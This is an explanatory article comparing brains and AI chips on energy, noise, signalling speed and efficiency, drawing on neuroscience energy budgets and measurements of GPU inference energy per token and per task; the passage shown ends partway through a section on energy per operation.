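# Does biological hardware limit or help intelligence? Energy, noise, analog signals and speed in neurons and digital machines

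## Neurons, chips and what it means for hardware to limit or help

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with electrical pulses and chemicals. The computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) use transistors, microscopic electronic switches on silicon chips. The two have little in common physically. The brain runs on about 20 watts, its cells signal unreliably, part of its processing uses continuously varying voltages, and its messages travel about a million times more slowly than signals in electronic circuits. Neuroscientists, engineers and philosophers disagree about how these differences affect intelligence. Some see the brain's hardware as a handicap that evolution worked around. Others think that features such as noise or scarce energy make brains better at what they do, and some hold that general intelligence needs living tissue.

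General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at roughly the level of a capable adult or above. These tasks include reasoning, using language, planning and coping with the physical world. The definition concerns performance, so it leaves open whether a system has experiences. It also sets no limits on speed or energy use, so a machine that needed a power station and a week to do what a person does in an afternoon would still count as generally intelligent, even though it would be impractical.

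### How a neuron works

A neuron collects signals on branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends its own signal down an output fibre, the axon. Both depend on a voltage across the cell's outer membrane, which ions (charged atoms) can cross only through special proteins. One of these proteins is a pump that uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, to push three sodium ions out and bring two potassium ions in. The pumps keep sodium about twelve times as concentrated outside the cell as inside, and potassium almost forty times as concentrated inside as outside. Potassium leaks back through the membrane much more easily than sodium does, so positive charge drains outward, and the inside of a resting neuron settles about 70 millivolts below the outside (OpenStax, *How Neurons Communicate*). The neuron is then something like a charged battery. Signals run the charge down, and signalling uses energy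 because the pumps have to restore it.

Signals arrive at synapses, the junctions between neurons. A chemical transmitter from the sending cell opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. At an excitatory synapse, positive ions flow in and the voltage rises a little. At an inhibitory synapse, the change makes the cell less likely to fire. These small changes vary continuously in size and add up at the base of the axon. If the total brings the voltage there to about −55 millivolts, sodium channels open, sodium rushes in, and the voltage jumps to about +40 millivolts. This jump is called a spike, or action potential. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input does not make a bigger spike. The sodium channels then shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls back. For a short time the neuron cannot fire again, which keeps most neurons below a few hundred spikes a second.

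The spike travels down the axon. Many axons have a fatty insulation, myelin, with gaps about a micrometre long. The spike jumps from gap to gap, which is faster and uses less energy than regenerating it at every point. At the far end, the spike opens calcium channels, and the calcium makes small packets of transmitter fuse with the membrane and release their contents into the gap between the cells. This last step takes about a millisecond and is partly random, which makes it one of several sources of noise in neurons. Synapses differ in how much one spike changes the next cell's voltage. These synaptic strengths change with experience and store much of what a brain has learned.

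### How a chip runs a neural network

Artificial neural networks descend from a 1943 proposal by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts, treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Modern networks keep the adding-up and drop most of the rest. Each artificial neuron computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

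where the x's are numbers from other units, the w's are learned weights (the counterpart of synaptic strengths) and f is a simple function, for instance one that turns negative totals into zero. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate, or MAC.

An AI accelerator is a chip that does a very large number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) at once. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes how Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) does this. The weights start in high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The TPU copies a block of weights into a smaller, faster memory on the processor itself, and from there into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, one weight per cell. Input values then stream through the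 grid. On each clock cycle, every cell multiplies its weight by the value reaching it, adds the running total from the cell above, and passes the new total down. The finished sums go back to memory for use in the next layer of the network.

A TPU v5p chip has eight grids, each of which does 16,384 MACs per tick. The chip's rated speed is 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, two to each MAC), which implies a clock of about 1.75 billion ticks a second. The voltages in these circuits stand for discrete symbols, and each stage restores its output to a clean high or low level, so small disturbances do not build up as they would in an analog circuit.

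Fetching a model's weights from memory often takes more energy and time than multiplying them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) reports that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times more. A model with 200 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 400 gigabytes. If it is split across 32 TPU v4 chips, each chip has to read 12.5 gigabytes, which takes about 10 milliseconds. A model that uses all its weights at every step therefore needs at least that long to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), however fast its multipliers are.

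The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip processes many users' requests together so that one fetch serves them all. *How To Scale Your Model* gives an example for a smaller chip, the TPU v5e, with a matrix of 67 million weights. The arithmetic for one input takes about a third of a microsecond and loading the weights takes about 83 microseconds, so memory limits the speed until a batch has roughly 270 inputs. This problem hardly arises in a brain. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (2026), points out that the strength of each synapse both stores information and helps process it, so the brain does not have to stop to fetch information.

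### The two side by side

The accelerator in the table below is Rubin, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA. Its power, memory and precision figures come from NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, and its transistor count comes from a description of the chip's architecture that NVIDIA published in July. Most of the brain figures come from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), which collected them from the neuroscience literature. The peak firing rate, the clock rate and the signal speeds are general textbook values.

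| | Human brain | One Rubin accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 W | about 1,800 W |
| Units | 86 billion neurons, 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ synapses | 336 billion transistors |
| Signalling rate | about 0.7 spikes per second per neuron on average, a few hundred at peak | 1–2 billion clock ticks per second, typical of such chips |
| Signal speed | about 1–100 metres per second along axons | about 10⁷–10⁸ metres per second in wires |
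| Precision | all-or-nothing spikes; about 4.7 bits per synapse | 4 to 64 bits per number |
| Memory | in the synapses, 59–590 terabytes | mostly beside the processor, 288 gigabytes |

Some of these rows are hard to compare directly. A transistor is far simpler than a neuron with thousands of synapses, and a single multiplier needs many transistors. The chip's power figure is also unsettled. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* passed on an unofficial report of 2,300 watts. The brain's memory figure is an estimate that multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits, and it assumes that all the distinguishable variation in a synapse's strength carries information. Rubin does about 33 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers, roughly a thousand times as many, so a figure for operations per second means little without the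 size of the numbers.

The scales also don't match, since the brain is a complete system and the chip is a component. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculated in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, need about six Rubin packages when stored at about 4 bits each.

### Ability, speed and cost

Hardware can affect which tasks a system can do at all, how fast it does them, and what resources it uses. People arguing about brains and machines often switch between these questions.

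Differences in parts rarely determine by themselves what a system can do. A general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out step by step, whether its switches are fast or slow. (Whether a mind is that sort of procedure, or depends on what its parts are made of, is the dispute over substrate independence.) But speed, energy use and size can limit ability when time or resources are fixed. A driver who recognises a pedestrian two seconds late may be unable to stop in time. An animal has to feed its brain from the food it can find and fit it inside its skull. When a model outgrows one chip, engineers can buy more, so the limit is money. Animals can't expand their brains this way, so energy and space may have put real limits on what brains can do.

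The 2023 paper *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* shows why the distinction matters. It argued that AI far beyond human ability was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because its computations would need more energy than civilisation can supply. The paper did not call such a system impossible in principle. Its energy estimate depended on the semiconductor technology of the day, and such estimates can become outdated as hardware improves. The paper's example was Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which drew 21 megawatts to do 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. About 48 Rubin chips now do as many for under 90 kilowatts, not counting the power used by surrounding equipment. This comparison overstates Rubin's advantage, because its operations use 4-bit numbers and Frontier's used 64-bit ones, though low precision is often good enough for a neural network.

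### Senses of "help"

The claim that a biological feature helps intelligence can mean at least three things, with different consequences for anyone building a machine.

Saying that a hardware feature helps intelligence can mean that it is an advantage in principle, one that any machine would gain from however good its other parts. Keeping memory where the computing happens is plausibly such an advantage, because chips use time and energy to move weights between memory and processor.

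Saying that a hardware feature helps can also mean that it is a good adaptation to a handicap. The neuroscientist Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, described the brain as "severely limited by its winning technology". Cells and molecules can connect and adapt in subtle ways, but neurons handle little energy for their size, which limits how much they can signal and how free of noise their signals are. On this view, the brain computes the way it does partly to get good results from weak components. An engineer with stronger components may have no reason to copy it.

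Hardware can also help in a historical sense, if its limits pushed evolution towards good algorithms. *Making BREAD* (2019) calls tight limits on energy "at one level a disadvantage", but says that evolution responded with very efficient ways of representing the environment. If that is right, engineers could use the algorithms without copying the energy shortage, by running them on hardware with plenty of power. They might also have found the algorithms without any shortage.

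One way to tell these apart is to imagine removing the feature. If it is an advantage in principle, performance falls on any hardware. If it is an adaptation to a handicap, it has no use once the handicap is removed. If the benefit was historical, removing the constraint now does no harm, because the algorithms already exist. The same constraint can both limit and help. Scarce energy, for example, may hold back every living brain and also have made the evolved design better than it would otherwise have been.

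### What "efficient" is a ratio of

Efficiency is output divided by input, so any comparison depends on which output and input are measured. Flight is the standard example. The research group AI Impacts collected figures for two animals and nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), to see how engineers compare with evolution as a guide to future AI. A monarch butterfly flies between 100 and 600 kilometres on a kilojoule, the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. A Boeing 747 burns about 474 megajoules per kilometre, so a kilojoule takes it about 2 millimetres. Measured by distance per unit of energy, the butterfly is roughly 50 to 300 million times as efficient.

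The butterfly weighs about 0.6 grams, however, and the 747 weighs hundreds of tonnes. If distance is multiplied by the mass moved, the 747 does better, at about 0.6 kilogram-metres per joule against the butterfly's 0.2. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* gives a physical argument for this second measure. An airliner that glides 20 metres forward for each metre it sinks must make up the lost height to stay level, which takes energy equal to its weight times the distance divided by 20. That is about 0.5 joules for each kilogram moved one metre, so the energy needed grows in proportion to mass. Distance per joule is still the better measure for someone who wants a small message carried across a valley, because they don't need to move 300 tonnes.

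The result depends just as much on what counts as input energy. The 2020 comparison ranked the wandering albatross first on mass times distance, at 1.4 to 3 kilogram-metres per joule, two to eight times better than the 747. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, which scored fifty times better than the best animal. But *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) reached the drone's figure of 111.7 by dividing a 26-day flight by the energy in one battery charge, leaving out the sunlight that kept the aircraft up. Counting a full charge for each day lowers the figure to about 4.3, not far above the albatross, and adding the solar power that the motors used directly would lower it further. The albatross also gets energy from outside, since it soars on the wind. AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence.

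Claims about brains go wrong in the same ways. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) calls brains "by far the most energy efficient computing devices that we know", and supports this by comparing the brain's 20 watts with a supercomputer that draws over a million times more. This compares only power, and Olin-Ammentorp objects to comparisons of this type because they ignore how much work each system does per second.

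The brain's 20 watts is small beside a Rubin chip's power draw but large for the body. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy, or close to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Energy limits the brain if a human brain with a larger supply would think better, and the brain is efficient if it uses less energy than some other machine doing the same work. Both could easily be true at once, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

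## Where the brain's 20 watts go

The 20-watt figure comes from the brain's glucose use, since glucose is almost its only fuel. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives a median of 77 milligrams a minute for a young adult. A gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules when the body burns it completely, so this rate equals 20 watts, or a little over 400 kilocalories a day. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure nearer 17 watts. Both figures overstate the energy available to neurons, because turning glucose into ATP loses roughly half the energy as heat.

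Scanners can show how much fuel a region of the brain takes up, but nobody can directly measure the energy used by the separate parts of a neuron in a working brain. Neuroscientists instead build a budget from the bottom up, counting ions to estimate how much of the total goes to spikes, synapses and everything else.

### Counting ions

Lennie estimates that when a synapse releases its transmitter, a charge of about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ coulombs enters the receiving cell. A sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, so about 420,000 ions come in. Pumping out three ions takes one ATP, so pumping them all out takes about 140,000 ATP. Lennie also estimates that a neuron in the human cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) makes about 17,500 synapses, and he assumes that half of them release no transmitter when a spike arrives. The receiving cells therefore use about 1.2 billion ATP for each spike.

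A membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, so the least charge that can produce a spike is the membrane's capacitance multiplied by the change in voltage. Real spikes use more because potassium channels begin to open before the sodium channels have shut. For a moment, potassium flowing out offsets sodium flowing in, so extra sodium has to enter to reach the same voltage, and the pumps must then remove all of it. In 1975, Alan Hodgkin estimated that about four times the minimum amount of sodium entered the squid giant axon, an unusually thick nerve fibre.

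Attwell and Laughlin (2001) calculated this energy use for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. Grey matter is the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Attwell and Laughlin had no equivalent measurements for mammals, so they used the squid's factor of four and estimated that spikes used the most energy.

Other researchers then measured mammalian spikes directly. In pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, sodium entry was only 1.24 times the minimum because the sodium and potassium currents barely overlap. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) applied this new factor to the old model of the cortex.

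| Share of signalling energy | 2001 budget | 2012 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receiving synapses | 34% | 50% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | about 6% | 9% |

Synapses use about 10 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute in both columns. Their share rises because the figure for spikes falls by 69%, which lowers the total for signalling from 30 micromoles to 20.4. Jamadar and colleagues report a more recent budget that goes further in the same direction, with synaptic transmission taking 49% of all the energy that grey matter uses and spikes 9%. White matter, which consists mostly of insulated axons, uses 58% of its ATP to maintain resting voltages.

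These estimates can be checked against measured fuel use, and the lower estimate of energy per spike made the match worse. Rat cortex uses 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, which covers both signalling and housekeeping, such as making proteins and moving materials around the cell. If housekeeping takes a quarter of the total, the 2001 budget predicts about 40 micromoles, within the measured range, but the 2012 budget predicts only 27.2. If housekeeping takes half, the 2012 figure rises to 40.7. Howarth and colleagues think uncertainty about housekeeping's share is the most likely reason for the shortfall. They may be right, but an uncertainty that large could also hide errors elsewhere in the budget.

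The check does catch large errors. In the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, the same team found that maintaining resting voltages takes 54% of signalling energy, mainly because the region's huge number of small neurons have long, thin axons. When they assumed that the axons' membranes leak as much as the cell bodies' do, the predicted total rose 3.5-fold, to more than twice what the tissue uses, so they could reject the assumption.

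### How many neurons can be active at once

Lennie turned the calculation round. Starting from the human cortex's fuel supply, he worked out how many spikes it could pay for.

1. Human cortex takes up about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. With 30 ATP from each glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, that supplies 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute.
2. Drugs that block the sodium–potassium pump cut the brain's energy use by about half, so the pumps' share is 1.7 × 10²¹.
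3. Keeping neurons and glia (the brain's supporting cells) at their resting voltages takes 1.3 × 10²¹.
4. The remainder, 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP a minute or 6.5 × 10¹⁸ a second, is available for the ion movements that spikes cause.
5. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons, and each spike costs the pumps 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP, counting its effects at the receiving synapses.

Dividing the supply by the number of neurons and by the cost of a spike gives

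6.5 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second,

or one spike per neuron about every six seconds. Individual neurons can fire hundreds of times faster than this, so the supply can support strong activity in only a few of them. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 a second, as a strong signal. At that rate 1 neuron in 312 can be active if all the others are silent. That is still about 60 million neurons. In the visual cortex, which has more fuel when the eyes are busy, he thought the proportion might reach 1 in 63, or possibly 1 in 25.

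Energy use climbs quickly above this limit. Lennie estimated that at an average of 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 a second it would use more than the whole body. He suggested that attention may be partly a way to ration energy among brain regions. The limit also favours codes in which few neurons fire at a time.

The figure of 0.16 is less secure than the reasoning behind it, because the energy left for spikes is the small difference between two large numbers and is very sensitive to both. If the pumps take 40% of the cortex's energy, the sustainable rate falls to 0.02 spikes a second. At 60% it rises to 0.30, and with the highest published value for glucose use it reaches 0.51. Several favourable assumptions together give 0.94. The average of about 0.7 that Olin-Ammentorp took from the literature is towards the top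 of this range. Lennie concluded that no single source of error matters much, which is true of most of his assumptions but not of these. If synapses fail 80% of the time, for example, the rate rises only to 0.24.

The 2012 revision loosens the limit only a little, because more than half the energy a spike uses goes to the synapses it reaches, and the revision did not change that part. Lennie took the energy needed to send a spike along the axon and dendrites from the 2001 budget, so his figure included the squid's factor of four. Replacing 4 with 1.24 reduces that figure from 9.2 × 10⁸ ATP to about 2.9 × 10⁸. The pumps then use around 1.6 × 10⁹ ATP for a spike and all its effects, and the sustainable average is about 0.22 spikes a second, or 1 strongly active neuron in roughly 230.

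### Computing and communicating

These budgets divide energy by parts of the cell. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (William Levy and Victoria Calvert, 2021) divides it by function. It estimates that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. Much of the rest of the 20 watts goes to other parts of the brain or turns into heat before any cell can use it.

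Their split between computation and communication depends on how they define computation. They treat each neuron as estimating a hidden feature of the world from its inputs, such as whether a horizontal bar is in view, and expressing the estimate in the time between one spike and the next. The energy for computation is the ATP used to restore the ion balance after excitatory currents flow into the cell during that interval. The energy for communication covers the spike, the axon's resting voltage and the recycling of transmitter packets. They also attribute about 27% of the cortex's power to growing and altering synapses, so in their accounting learning uses more energy than computation.

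Levy and Calvert used the energy a neuron needs for computation and for communication to predict how many inputs it should have. Each additional input improves the neuron's estimate but takes energy to process. Communication takes much more energy, and every spike uses it whether the estimate is good or bad. A neuron that fired after only a few inputs would use that energy to send very little information, so the number of inputs that gives the most information per joule should be fairly high. Their two predictions were about 2,000 and 2,500 successful synaptic transmissions per spike. If three in four transmissions fail, and the inputs fire as often as the neuron itself, this requires 8,000 to 10,000 synapses. Lennie's anatomical figure of 17,500 is about twice that.

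The split between communication and computation depends on how computation is defined. In a commentary, *Brain Power* (2021), the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian called computation "a more subtle concept" than communication and noted that it generally means any transformation of inputs into outputs. On this wider reading, some of what Levy and Calvert count as communication could belong to computation, since the timing and strength of the signals a synapse passes on affect the result. Using an earlier definition, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) assigned 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1, compared with Levy and Calvert's 35 to 1 in 2021. By that earlier definition, one part of the computation used close to the least energy per bit that physics allows.

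The 0.1 watts also looks low compared with the other budgets. Howarth and colleagues attributed half of all signalling energy to the receiving synapses, where the excitatory currents flow. At about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per ATP, Lennie's figures imply that these currents take roughly 0.3 watts in the human cortex, even with his very low estimate of the firing rate. So both measurement and definition make the ratio of 35 uncertain. It is safer to conclude that neurons use most of their signalling energy to move signals and keep the wires ready, much as AI chips use more energy to fetch weights than to multiply them.

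### Hard thinking costs little extra

Difficult mental work hardly raises the brain's energy use, even though spikes take a lot of energy. Jamadar and colleagues report that a demanding task adds only about 5% to what the brain uses at rest, which is less than one watt. Local changes can be much larger. Lennie cites a rise of about half in the visual cortex's glucose use when people go from darkness to a flickering display. But increases in some regions come with decreases in others, and the total changes little. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) reviews the measurements and finds that whole-brain changes range from undetectable to about 10%. A 5% rise in the brain's energy use raises the whole body's by about 1%. The same review finds no evidence for the popular claim that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day by thinking. In the laboratory, professional players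 used about as much energy during a game as when sitting at rest.

The resting brain is not idle, which weakens the comparison. A person told to lie still and think of nothing goes on hearing, remembering and planning, so the 5% is the difference between two kinds of mental activity, not the total energy that thought uses. Neurons also cannot switch off completely, because they need some spontaneous firing to avoid a build-up of toxic by-products. When researchers kept mice short of food, neurons in the visual cortex fired as often as before and saved energy by letting their resting voltages vary more.

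Jamadar and colleagues offer a reason why evolution might have kept the baseline so high. Models suggest that a quieter brain would use less energy but respond slowly when a task began, whereas a brain that is already active can respond quickly using little extra energy. This evidence is still tentative because most of it comes from modelling, but it fits Lennie's picture of a nearly fixed energy supply that the brain redistributes according to need. On either account, the limit restricts how much of the cortex can be active at once, and a person who finds a problem hard is not running short of power.

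### Food and the size of the brain

The brain's energy supply could change over evolutionary time, but food may have limited how large brains could grow. Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2011), whose estimates appear in *Estimated cost of mammalian cerebral cortex and cerebellum*, a page in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements, found that the energy budget per neuron is roughly the same across mammals of different brain sizes. At the human rate of 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, each neuron uses about a quarter of a billionth of a watt, so an ancestor that doubled its neurons would have needed another 400 kilocalories a day. The burden of feeding the brain is heaviest in early childhood.

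Mammals with large brains for their size tend to have higher resting metabolic rates, and the human brain uses a lot of energy even by primate standards. It is harder to establish how our ancestors met this energy demand. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 that a richer diet allowed the gut, which also uses a lot of energy, to shrink as the brain grew. In 2011 Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested the idea on 100 mammal species and found that, after accounting for body fat, species with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts. That result weakens the gut explanation but leaves open others, such as a higher energy intake overall or less energy used for movement.

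The human cortex also seems to save energy by being less active. Lennie calculated that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in a rat's, because human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses, yet human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram. If both figures are right, a much smaller share of our neurons than of a rat's can be active at any moment, so larger brains may have required lower activity.

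Even a firm limit on brain size would only partly limit intelligence. Elephants and some whales have larger brains than people do, and so did Neanderthals. An abundant food supply could have supported more neurons without increasing intelligence, which also depends on how the neurons connect and what they learn.

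## Whether brains still use less energy than AI for the same work

Comparing the brain's 20 watts with a chip's hundreds leaves out how much work each does. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured an NVIDIA B300, a data-centre GPU, as it wrote text for sixteen users at once. The GPU drew 869 watts, as much as 43 brains, and produced 2,346 tokens a second. At about two tokens to a word, that is as many words as 350 people talking at a normal pace, for roughly an eighth of the energy their brains would use. But the GPU was running Qwen3-1.7B, a small model whose answers are much less reliable than a large one's, so energy per word doesn't show whether it used less energy for the same work.

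Whether brains use less energy than AI depends on whether we compare the energy used per word, per elementary operation, or for learning.

### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp started from speech. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a brain running on 20 watts uses

20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

The figure is 12 joules per word at 100 words a minute and 4 joules at 300. He then took public measurements of 12 large language models on NVIDIA GPUs, assumed two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

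Newer measurements support this, at least for mid-sized models. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 generative models on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, which has 32 billion weights, used 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation at its most efficient setting. That is about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure.

The largest models come out about even with the brain, which uses 6 joules per word. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated that a model of the most capable class uses a median of 0.31 watt-hours (about 1,100 joules) per query when served efficiently at scale. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the study, gives the length of a typical reply as about 300 tokens, which makes 3.7 joules per token. That is 7.4 joules per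 word at half a word per token, or 5 at the three-quarters of a word per token that Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) use in *Photons = Tokens*.

The human figure is at least as uncertain. Olin-Ammentorp attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, although a person who is talking is also seeing, breathing and keeping their balance. He argues that this is fair because the brain can't switch those processes off. Counting only the extra energy gives a much lower figure. Hard mental work adds less than a watt to the brain's resting use, which at 200 words a minute is under 0.3 joules a word, about the same as Qwen 3 32B. Counting all the energy used in a day gives a much higher figure. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that the average person speaks about 16,000 words a day. The brain uses 1.7 million joules in that time, or 108 joules per spoken word, and the whole body, at about 100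 watts, uses 540 joules per word.

Six joules is a fair middle figure because it describes a brain that is talking the whole time, and engineers usually measure chips when they are busy too. Data centres also use power for idle machines, cooling and ordinary processors. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites a Google measurement in which these brought the total to about 1.7 times what the active AI chips used. Chung and colleagues counted only the GPUs, so their figures need a similar correction, but it is too small to reverse a twentyfold difference.

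Energy per word is also a poor measure for difficult questions. A reasoning model writes a long draft that the user may never read, then gives a short answer. In tests by Chung and colleagues, problem-solving replies averaged 6,988 tokens, against 717 for conversation. Each token also used more energy, because unfinished drafts take up GPU memory and leave room for fewer users at once. As a result, a problem-solving reply used 25 times as much energy as a conversational one. People also think before they speak, and the 6-joule figure leaves out that time, so whole tasks make a better comparison.

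The table below converts the energy used for several tasks into the time a 20-watt brain could run on it. Google published its figure for its Gemini assistant in 2025. Ostrovsky's figure comes from *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, and includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Yang and Armour tested 86 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their figures and those of Chung and colleagues include only the energy used by the GPUs.

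| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Brain time at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Average conversational reply (Chung and colleagues) | 0.05 | 9 seconds |
| Median Gemini text prompt (Google) | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Median query to a model of the most capable class (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.31 | 56 seconds |
| Free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| Average problem-solving reply (Chung and colleagues) | 1.3 | just under 4 minutes |
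| Correct answer to a competition maths problem (Yang and Armour) | 1.5–50 | 4.5 minutes to 2.5 hours |

A person who needs ten minutes to write a reply as good as the chatbot's uses several times more energy than the chatbot does, but one who can answer the same question in a sentence, off the top of their head, uses less.

The maths problems allow the best comparison, since an answer is either right or wrong. They come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which gives strong school students three hours for 15 problems. A brain uses 4 watt-hours in the 12 minutes available for each problem, so a student who solved half of them would use 8 watt-hours per correct answer. The table's range of 1.5 to 50 watt-hours covers models that got at least 80% right, and data-centre overheads would raise it to about 2.6 to 85. The most efficient models were more accurate than this hypothetical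 student and used less energy, while the least efficient used about ten times as much.

Models of similar ability can differ 33-fold in energy use, so it is hard to give one figure for AI. On a wider set of tests, Yang and Armour found that IBM's Granite 4.2, with 30 billion weights and its reasoning switched off, scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours. Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights and no reasoning, scored 79.5 and used 49. Across 44 pairs of tests on the same model with reasoning on and off, switching it on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. The score fell in eight of the pairs, in some cases because the tests capped the length of a reply and cut models off before they finished reasoning. Yang and Armour could not measure the closed models sold by the leading companies, so the energy those use per correct answer is less certain.

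### Serving one user at a time

The favourable figures for AI come from machines that serve many people at once. Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect of batching with a simple formula for the energy per token:

E(b) ≈ (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy each request adds, and k is the fixed energy that the whole batch shares in each step, such as the energy for loading the weights. On the B300, Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured 994 millijoules per token with one user and 347 with sixteen. With m set to 304 millijoules and k to 690, the formula matches their measurements at all six batch sizes they tried to within 4%. But each of the sixteen users waited three times as long for a token as a single user did.

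Hardly any of this energy goes into arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B needs about 3.6 billion MACs to write a token when the conversation is 16,000 tokens long. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated a detailed layout of a multiplying circuit and found that each MAC takes 246 femtojoules. That comes to 0.89 millijoules per token, less than a thousandth of what the GPU used for a single user.

Part of the rest goes to moving data. For every token, the GPU reads about 2 gigabytes of weights and about 1.9 gigabytes of stored results from earlier in the conversation, known as the key-value cache. At the memory's full speed, this takes about half a millisecond of the 2.15 milliseconds that a single user waits. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the remainder to the layers of software and instructions that let a GPU run any program. They inferred this from the timings and did not trace the software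 itself.

Users in a batch share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. With sixteen users, these caches make up 30 of the 32 gigabytes that the GPU reads at each step, so the term m in the formula doesn't go away however large the batch. A cache grows with the length of its conversation, and at 128,000 tokens it takes up about 15 gigabytes, more than seven times as much as the model.

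Large models lose more efficiency when they serve one person at a time. Yang and Armour ran seven model set-ups on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one request at a time. They used 9.8 to 33 joules per token, on average 6.6 times as much as when the machine was fully loaded. Output fell elevenfold while power fell by only a third, because GPUs waiting for data still draw most of their power. At two tokens per word, that is 20 to 66 joules per word, between three and eleven times the brain's 6.

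The brain is efficient without batching. It has no weights to fetch, and it can respond to a single event immediately. It also can't batch, since nobody can hold sixteen conversations at the same time. The fair comparison depends on the job. A company that runs a chatbot has thousands of requests to batch. A robot has to react to its surroundings immediately, often on a limited battery, and for this kind of work the brain's advantage is large.

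Engineers may be able to reduce that advantage with more specialised chips. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's company, Exstill, has designed a chip that holds a small model's weights and its users' conversations beside the arithmetic circuits. It runs only one model architecture, though the weights can change. In their simulations, the chip uses 0.52 millijoules per token with a redesigned model that predicts text as well as Qwen3-1.7B. That is 1/690 of the energy a B300 GPU uses to serve the same twelve users. Exstill has not yet built the chip. The GPU in the comparison runs standard software, and the company estimates that hand-tuned software would narrow the gap by about half. Even so, most of the GPU's extra energy use seems to come from being able to run any model of any size, which a brain doesn't have to do.

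### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp also compared single operations. A synaptic operation is one spike acting through one synapse, and he set it against one MAC on a chip. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes a second and 20 watts, the brain manages

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per joule.

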